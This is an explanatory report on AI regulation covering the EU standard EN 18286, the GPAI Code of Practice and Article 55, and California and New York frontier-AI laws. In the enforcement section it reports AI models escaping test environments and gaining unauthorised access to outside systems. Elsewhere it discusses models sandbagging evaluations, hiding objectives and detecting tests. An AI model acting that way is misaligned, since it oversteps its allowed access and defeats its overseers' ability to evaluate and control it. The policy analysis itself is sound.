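The last step is citation, for which the Commission adopted Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and published the reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation's legal effect to 14 October 2026. A company that followed the standard before that date gained no presumption of conformity, and companies will lose the presumption if the Commission removes the reference.

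The presumption concerns a duty that does not yet apply. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, attribute the delay to the late arrival of standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

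The delay shows how much a law of this kind depends on its standards. The requirements had been law since 2024, but legislators concluded that enforcing them before companies had an agreed way to show compliance would cost too much. The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for older systems. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change.

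### What the presumption covers

Article 40 of the Act gives a presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". Annex ZA of the standard shows that extent by matching the standard's clauses to articles of the Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a public enquiry draft that differs in places from the published standard, shows how such a table works. Nearly all the table's entries concern parts of Article 17. For instance, clause 8.5 corresponds to the duty to have procedures for managing data, and clause 9.5 to the duty to have procedures for reporting serious incidents. One paragraph of Article 17 is marked "Not covered", so a company that follows the standard is not presumed to comply with that paragraph.

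Clause 8.4 corresponds to the duty to have procedures for testing a system before, during and after development. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It has a written test plan, staff who follow it and a complete record of the results, but it chose tests too weak to detect that the software marks down older applicants. The company would be presumed to comply with Article 17, but the software would not be presumed accurate or fair.

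Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9. The table in the draft lists this requirement as covered by the standard only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. A provider therefore cannot use EN 18286 to show that its risk management is adequate, and has to show this separately before it can rely on this part of the presumption.

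JTC 21 planned other standards for the system itself. The draft lists one on risk management for Article 9, one on datasets for Article 10, one on logging, transparency and human oversight for Articles 12 to 14, and two for Article 15, one on accuracy and robustness and one on cybersecurity. EN 18286 sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on acceptable risk. The provider has to work out what its system needs and keep evidence that it met those needs.

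There is also some doubt about whether Article 40's presumption of conformity covers Article 17. In the 2024 wording, the presumption for high-risk systems applied to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter (Articles 8 to 15), which concern the system. Article 17 is in Section 3, which sets out the provider's duties. The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request also describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. But a recital in the Digital Omnibus implies that standards can give a presumption about "requirements or obligations" in general, and *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that EN 18286 gives one for Article 17. Even if the broader reading is correct, the presumption for Article 17 concerns only how the provider manages its work.

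Customers could easily misread the title of the standard. The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and notes that this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which includes customers' expectations. It defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled, and accepts a review of documents as one source of that evidence. A hospital told that its supplier has a "verified quality management system" may assume that somebody tested the product, even though, under these definitions, an auditor may only have read the supplier's files.

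The standard still has practical value. A company that records its changes, investigates complaints and puts a named person in charge of each decision is more likely to notice a fault, and an investigator will find it easier to reconstruct what went wrong.

### When a provider may assess itself

Article 43 determines who must assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act before it goes on sale. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, the provider does this alone, whether or not it follows a harmonised standard.

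Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception in Annex III. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications written by the Commission, to show that the system meets Articles 8 to 15. If the relevant standards do not exist, or a provider has applied only part of them, the provider must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. EN 18286 covers quality management, which falls under Article 17, so applying it is not enough to let a face-recognition company assess itself. The company will have to wait for the standards on the system itself. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for those products.

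Annex VI to the Act sets out three steps for self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the system meets Articles 8 to 15. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation. A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to have met the requirement in the first step. The other two steps depend heavily on documents the provider has written about its own product.

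Such documents now take little effort to produce. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Marino, Hunter and colleagues prompted a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation like that a provider might use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Each described a plausible but fictional AI system. Legal experts then read every excerpt and recorded whether the system violated particular articles of the Act. The researchers wanted a benchmark for testing how well language models judge compliance, but their method also shows that a lawyer can assess a system's compliance from a document even if the system does not exist.

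The excerpts were much shorter than the file a provider must keep, and nobody asked the experts to tell real documentation from invented. An inspector who requested logs, source code or a demonstration would soon discover that a system did not exist, but would find it harder to discover that a real system was worse than its paperwork. The Act also discourages invention with fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover for providers that give authorities incorrect information.

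Documents that take little effort to produce are weaker evidence of safety. When a thorough file took months of work, it showed at least that the provider had spent months thinking about the system. If careful and careless providers can now produce equally convincing files, a convincing file is little evidence that its provider was careful. Records that are hard to fabricate, such as raw test logs or results that outsiders can reproduce, keep more of their value.

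### Citing a standard with restrictions

The Commission can also cite a standard but withhold the presumption from part of it. It did this in January 2025 with EN 18031, a three-part standard on the cybersecurity of radio equipment such as phones and smart toys. Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138 lists the three parts with notices that limit their legal effect.

The best-known notice concerns passwords. A manufacturer could follow the password requirements in EN 18031 and still let the owner use a device without setting a password. The Commission decided that the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the corresponding security requirement if the user is allowed not to set and use a password. A manufacturer can still sell such a device, but must go to a notified body for approval because it can't rely on the standard.

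Another notice concerns secure updates for equipment that handles money. The standard offered several ways to secure an update, including digital signatures and access controls, and a manufacturer could meet its assessment criteria by using just one. The Commission considered that no single method was enough to protect financial assets, so meeting those criteria gave no presumption of conformity. The Commission also excluded every passage headed "rationale" or "guidance", because a manufacturer cannot comply with an explanation of why a requirement exists.

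The Commission also used a restriction against subjective criteria when it cited EN 301 489-13, a standard on electromagnetic compatibility for citizens' band radios. If a result depends on a tester's opinion, two laboratories can examine the same radio and reach opposite conclusions. A presumption of conformity based on such a test would depend partly on which laboratory the manufacturer chose.

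Each notice removes the presumption of conformity for a specific part of the standard or under a specific condition, while the rest of the standard keeps its effect. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider of a biometric system must also have a notified body assess the restricted part if the Commission has cited a relevant standard with a restriction.

Restrictions only help if somebody notices the weakness in a standard. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object if it thinks a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission must then decide whether to maintain, restrict or withdraw its reference to the standard. A researcher or campaign group that finds a flaw has no right to start this procedure and has to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

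The Commission could also write its own common specifications, which would give the same presumption. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate.

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that earn money by selling standards, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law. An Irish builder had sued its supplier after crushed stone used under a youth centre in Dublin swelled and cracked the building. The Court held that it could therefore interpret the European harmonised standard covering that kind of stone, and stressed that the Commission has to monitor the development of harmonised standards in detail.

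The Court also held that EU law's presumption that such products were fit for use did not bind the Irish judges, who had to decide under ordinary sales law whether the stone was fit for its purpose. The presumption existed to let building products move freely between countries.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. Shops still sell EN 18286 as a download, but the Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards once they become part of EU law.

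The ruling did not settle whether the public may see how a standard is drafted. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that a few large technology companies dominated the drafting of the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to have the names and employers of JTC 21's members published, along with the minutes of their meetings, and it wanted consultants to disclose their clients. When the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry, she noted that the standards bodies would have to make both technical choices and discretionary ones about the appropriate level of safety and of protection for fundamental rights.

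The Commission had earlier told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In its reply to Anjinho, it acknowledged a duty to monitor the work and assess the result, but said it could not interfere with the technical content. It also said it held no documents showing whom JTC 21's experts worked for, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each one. It argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not apply to them, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's business.

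The Commission answered the charge of corporate dominance by citing a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European trade union body ETUC coordinates, reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded. If all 49 who did not respond worked in industry, the share could be as low as 38 percent. It also depends on who counts as independent, which is hard to judge when consultants do not have to name their clients. The survey is some evidence against the claim that a few companies dominate, but a count of members cannot show who wrote the text or whose objections prevailed.

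The Commission had a better argument against applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and much of the expertise the committee needs. This explains why JTC 21 includes experts with an interest in the outcome, but not why their employers should be secret. Companies that will rely on a presumption of conformity are helping to decide what evidence they need to get it, so outsiders have good reason to want to know who they are.

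Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, decided the case on 25 November 2026, six weeks after EN 18286 gained legal effect, and found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days after the decision, reports that she also encouraged the Commission to press CEN and CENELEC for greater transparency and suggested ways to do so. The Ombudsman oversees EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so she examined the Commission's conduct and did not have to decide whether EN 18286 is a good standard.

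## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

EN 18286 is for companies whose AI has a particular high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread through the many products built on a model.

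The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. Computing work is a proxy for danger, but the presumption favours caution because a provider that considers its model harmless has to argue that it is.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 sets out these providers' duties. Point (a), as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires them to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks".

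"With a view to" describes the purpose of the tests, not their result, so a provider that red-teams its model competently, keeps good records and finds nothing has done what point (a) requires, even if the tests missed something. "State of the art" is a relative standard, so if nobody has a good test for hidden objectives, a provider can meet that standard with a poor one.

Point (b) separately requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", including those that arise during a model's development, and doesn't mention tests. If a provider ran every test under point (a), learned that its model gives useful help with pathogens, and released it unchanged, the provider would have complied with (a) but breached (b). Clean test results don't satisfy (b) either, since a risk can remain possible after a test has failed to find it. But mitigating a risk only means reducing it,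 and the article doesn't specify by how much.

The remaining duties concern serious incidents and cybersecurity. Article 55 doesn't require a provider to show that its model is safe, nor does it treat testing as proof that the provider has dealt with the risk. Recital 114 adds that providers should assess and mitigate risks continuously, so testing before release isn't enough. It also allows internal testing as an alternative to independent testing.

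Seth and Sankarapu classify the evidence accepted under Article 55 as a mix of model behaviour and documentation. They judge that outsiders could verify the resulting claims only in part, and only with special access.

### How the code assesses a risk

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies much of what the article leaves open. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text and a statement in which the drafters say they expected only 5 to 15 providers to face these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

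A company that signs the code first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risk. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks the model might pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company then writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

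Next it analyses each risk, partly by evaluating the model. The evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. These demanding requirements address several of the weaknesses that make a null result hard to interpret.

The code also requires evaluations to have "external validity", which its glossary defines as being calibrated well enough for the results to serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". According to the glossary, a provider may demonstrate this by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. But documenting a difference doesn't show how much it matters. A provider could record that its model often suspects it is being tested and still not know how the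 model behaves when it doesn't suspect this.

Finally, the company estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. It may use numbers, but the code also allows a label such as "moderate". A regulator given only a label would not have the numerical probability needed to weigh the two possible errors against each other using Kaplan's formula.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For example, a company might define the first tier as being able to explain published research on a pathogen, and the second as being able to guide a novice through the laboratory work. The framework must describe the safeguards each tier requires.

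Basing tiers on capabilities makes sense, because a model that really can't guide the novice poses no danger in that respect, whatever its objectives. But a finding that a model has not reached the second tier is a null result, with the usual difficulties, such as the chance that the tests missed a capability the model has. Tiers are also less suited to loss of control, which depends on what a model is inclined to do as well as on what it can do. The code lets companies include such inclinations in their tiers but doesn't require them to.

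The company then has to justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. The code does not define "acceptable" or set a maximum probability of catastrophe. The glossary defines the acceptance criteria as those in the company's own framework. Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and the signatory makes that determination.

If a company's framework makes the second tier the limit and tests put the model in the first, that result can be enough for the company to find the risk acceptable and release the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can still object that the tiers were inappropriate or that the justification was poor.

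The code's main protection against overconfidence is a compulsory safety margin, which must allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. Examples include evaluators' failure to bring out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

The code sets no minimum size for the margin. Suppose the second tier begins at 70 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the company sets its own limit at 60 percent. A model that scores 55 percent passes. If earlier assessments of this kind had been as much as 20 points too low, a margin of 10 points would be inadequate. A company could make that comparison from its own records, and the code's reference to past accuracy suggests doing so, but the code doesn't require it. No margin of this kind would help much if a model can deliberately score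 low on the test.

### Outside evaluators and the report to the AI Office

The code goes further than Recital 114 on independent testing. A signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to doing its own evaluations. These evaluators should have enough time (the code's example is at least 20 business days) and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they should also get the model's activations, which would partly address Seth and Sankarapu's complaint about access.

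There are two exceptions. One is for models that the company considers at least as safe as an earlier one. The other applies if the company searches early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable, because a shortage of evaluators could otherwise stop every release. But a model isn't any safer because its developer couldn't find an evaluator, and the code lets the company decide how much extra caution is needed.

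The company reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". This second requirement is one of the best in the code because the company must say in advance what would prove it wrong. It must revise the report if, among other things, a serious incident or a new development undermines its evaluations. It must normally send an update on its most capable models every six months.

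The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Five samples can show an official what a test looked like, but they are a weak check on its results. If 1 percent of the outputs were harmful, five samples would include a harmful one only about 5 percent of the time.

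The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. The company sends the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim version. If a customer is told that a model's report is "with the AI Office", that means only that the company has sent it.

### Models judged as safe as an earlier one

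A company can avoid some of this work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or immaterial increases. It must also have no *known* difference from the reference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

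If a model passes, the company doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators before release, give independent researchers free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of the report. If the model passes for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

A lighter route makes sense when a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined, because their time is probably better spent on something new. But the comparison relies on capability benchmarks, and two models with the same scores can behave very differently. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, but a new version could also behave worse than the old one. A developer unaware of such a change could still meet the condition about known differences. The company can therefore use the absence of known differences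 to skip the outside evaluation that might have found one.

The reference model may also have had little scrutiny. Any model on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without going through the code's assessment, provided the company has enough information about it and there are no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. For a later model to qualify, the company must have completed the assessment and sent the report to the AI Office.

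Small increases could also add up. A model that passes the comparison can become the reference for the next model, and the code doesn't require comparing later models with the first. Ten successive increases of 2 percentage points, each arguably minor, would total 20 points.

If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. The rest of the code still applies during that time, so a company with reason to think the newer model's risks are unacceptable can't wait until the six months are over to act.

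### Relying on the code

A code of practice has less legal force than a harmonised standard, although the European Commission describes both as practical tools for complying with the Act. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard would give them a presumption of conformity, which the authorities would have to rebut. A signatory can argue that it complies with the law because it follows the code, but the Commission can reject that argument.

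The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. It may be smaller in practice, since the Commission would have to establish a breach before fining anyone.

The code also affects companies that haven't signed it. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety chapter, and Meta among the companies that declined. Companies that decline must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

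JTC 21's current standards won't change this soon. Article 40 allows for standards on general-purpose models, but *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation circulated by the Council of the EU, describes the committee's work as concerning high-risk systems. The Commission does not appear to have announced plans for a standard on general-purpose models. If one copied the code's wording, a company's own finding that a risk is acceptable could help the company earn a presumption of conformity. The Commission could prevent this with a restriction like the one it placed on passwords.

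The chapter contains one express presumption, in Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk within a company. Measure 8.1 is "presumed to be fulfilled" if, as appropriate to the risks, the company assigns oversight, management, monitoring and assurance in the ways the code describes. For example, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. A document can prove quite well who has which job, but the presumption doesn't cover whether those people make good decisions.

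The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how to interpret this commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the measures and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It also offers companies a detailed checklist, which should make it easier to spot a company where nobody is responsible for a risk.

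### From company frameworks to public rules

Much of the code's structure came from the companies' own safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks and define the risks they would consider intolerable.

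The code's drafters kept the main elements of companies' safety frameworks, including capability tiers, safeguards for each tier and a decision on whether to proceed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the code's safety measures to what companies were already doing. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety practices aligned with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). California used the same frameworks more directly, by requiring large developers to publish and comply with them.

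Starting from company practice had advantages. The companies had tried these methods on actual models, which few others had done. It was also fast. The experts finished the code in nine months, while more than three years passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and the legal effect of EN 18286. The AI Office was also short of specialists, and the drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

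The code also lets a regulator track promises that companies used to make voluntarily. A company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes, but a signatory to the code must explain each change in a log and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

One objection to the code is that the regulated companies helped decide what counts as evidence against them. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. Many measures require only "appropriate" steps, and best practice can be enough for those. Other measures require the state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond best practice, so the companies' consensus isn't always enough.

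Seth and Sankarapu argue that once governments accept a convenient proxy for safety, later rules are likely to adopt it too, though they present this as a reasonable expectation, not a proven mechanism. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the chapter might indicate the norms that would shape global expectations, so the code's influence could reach well beyond Europe.

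There is a stronger case for borrowing the companies' evaluation methods than for letting each company set its own risk limit. Running a good evaluation takes technical skill, which the companies have. But that skill doesn't settle how much risk of catastrophe the public should bear, and a company that wants to sell the model is poorly placed to decide.

The AI Office has started to restrict one inherited feature, the "marginal-risk" clause, which lets a company judge its model by how much risk it adds to what rival models already pose. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that these clauses may apply only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Without these limits, one company's release of a dangerous model could make the next company's risk look acceptable.

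### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked about security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

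Accidents during safety testing were a harder test of Article 55. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner had misconfigured the environment, giving Claude real internet access during what should have been a simulation.

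These accidents show why it matters that the Act separates testing from mitigation. The companies were running the kind of evaluation that point (a) requires, and in doing so they may have failed to control a risk from development, which point (b) covers.

Whether the Act applies at that stage is disputed, because it has exemptions for research before a product goes on sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Under that reading, the Act protects people outside the test, but the Commission can act only after containment has failed.

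The Commission has asked both companies how many incidents occurred, whether they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, though a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The Commission has not yet penalised either company.

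So far the Commission has relied largely on what the companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

Article 92 of the AI Act already allows the AI Office to evaluate models. According to the European Commission's summary, the Office can also appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments. The Commission's evaluators will have less reason than a provider to want a favourable result, but a model that can detect a company's tests may also detect the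 Commission's.

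## State AI laws in California, New York, Colorado and Texas

The EU code lets each company decide whether the risk from its model is acceptable. SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, proposed a stricter test. The developer of a very large model would have had to decide whether it could rule out that the model was dangerous. Legislators rewrote that test twice, and the governor vetoed the bill. Most of the state laws that followed either require disclosure or reward good procedure.

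### SB 1047: three versions of the developer's duty

The 8 April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and any others likely to perform as well. Before training such a model, a developer had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

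This put an absence claim, that a model lacked certain capabilities, into the bill. The definition included capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model, so a developer couldn't rely on the model's refusals. The developer had to certify the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury. The draft excused an honest mistake if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other duties.

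Before training there is no model to test, so the draft let a developer make the determination by comparing the planned model with another. The planned model had to be one that would score lower on general benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or one that already had a determination. Unlike the similar comparison in the EU code, this one allowed no increases, so general capability could not have risen gradually over a series of comparisons. But the comparison used general ability to rule out a particular danger. A model trained mostly on virology papers might be weaker overall than an older model and still be more useful to someone growing a pathogen.

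A developer that could not make the determination could still train and sell its model. But it had to be able to shut the model down, protect it against theft and follow a written safety protocol, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Making the determination exempted the developer from those duties. A developer could also make it after training, by running tests, if its protocol had specified the tests and the passing results in advance. Specifying the passing results in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad one. But a null result could free the developer from the safeguards that would be needed if that result was wrong.

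By 5 June, the California Legislature had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", which described its legal effect without implying that the model was safe. The developer still had to vouch for the absence of a hazardous capability, now by providing "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one and would not come close to having one. Under the draft, reasonable assurance did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but the draft set no minimum, so a developer that was 80 percent sure and one that was 99.9 percent sure could both claim to have it.

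The bill that the California Legislature passed in August had no exemption and required every covered developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. It concerns conduct, so meeting minutes, test plans and expert advice are good evidence of it. A developer could therefore meet the standard even if its model turned out to be dangerous.

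A separate clause barred a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Because that clause concerned the model, perfect records would not have been a complete defense. But a court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, so the records would still have been relevant.

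The bill would also have required the developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 2026 to check its compliance. The auditor could have reported full compliance without testing the model, after confirming that the developer had a testing procedure, followed it and kept the records.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He was objecting to the use of cost and computing power as proxies for danger, and that objection would have applied even if every test in the bill had been perfect.

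### SB 53: publish, comply and don't mislead

A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill, *SB 53*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks and uses outside evaluators.

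When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report must give the results of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any". A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers must also report to a state agency, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

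The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added this exception by amendment and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. BillTrack50 (2025) gives the final maximum as $1 million. For a company at the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, compared with up to 3 percent under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

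SB 53 doesn't require developers to prove that a model is safe. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model gives real help with making a pathogen. If the developer's framework allows release with extra monitoring, it can lawfully release the model after publishing the result and adding the monitoring. If the framework rules out releasing such a model, the same release is unlawful. A developer that commits to strict limits therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

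The rule on misleading statements could do more to keep developers from overstating what test results prove. A developer might write, "Our evaluations show that this model has no hidden objectives." That sentence could be misleading even if every test result behind it is accurate, because tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives. The developer would face little risk under the Act if it wrote instead that its tests had found no hidden objectives and that the model had often suspected it was being tested.

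The first kind of developer can use the exception only if it was both sincere and reasonable. Sincerity alone would not protect a company that ignored its own logs showing that the model recognised tests. The reasonableness requirement is a weaker safeguard if every company makes the same sort of claim, because a court may then treat the claim as normal. The attorney general would also have to learn what was in the logs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) recounts that an earlier version of SB 53 required a yearly independent audit of each large developer's compliance with its own protocol. Such audits would have helped, but legislators removed the requirement. The attorney general now depends on the published reports and on whistleblowers, whom the Act protects.

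### New York's RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York's legislature came closer to regulating the danger itself when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The act required large developers to write a safety protocol and to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also prohibited them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was much the same rule as the release ban in SB 1047.

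Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the follow-up bill, introduced in January 2026, largely aligns the Act with California's SB 53. The legislature passed that bill in March, and the amended Act no longer contains the ban on deployment.

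New York kept a few stricter rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, though the Act omits the third-party audit requirement in earlier drafts. The 2025 text allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the new cap at $1 million per violation. The rules take effect in January 2027.

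The amendment changed what evidence a court could consider relevant. Under the 2025 text, the attorney general could have argued that a model was too dangerous to deploy even though its developer had followed every procedure. The court could then have weighed clean test results against a leaked memo about the model's awareness of tests. Under the amended Act, the court has no reason to weigh them unless the developer has misdescribed the risk or violated its own framework.

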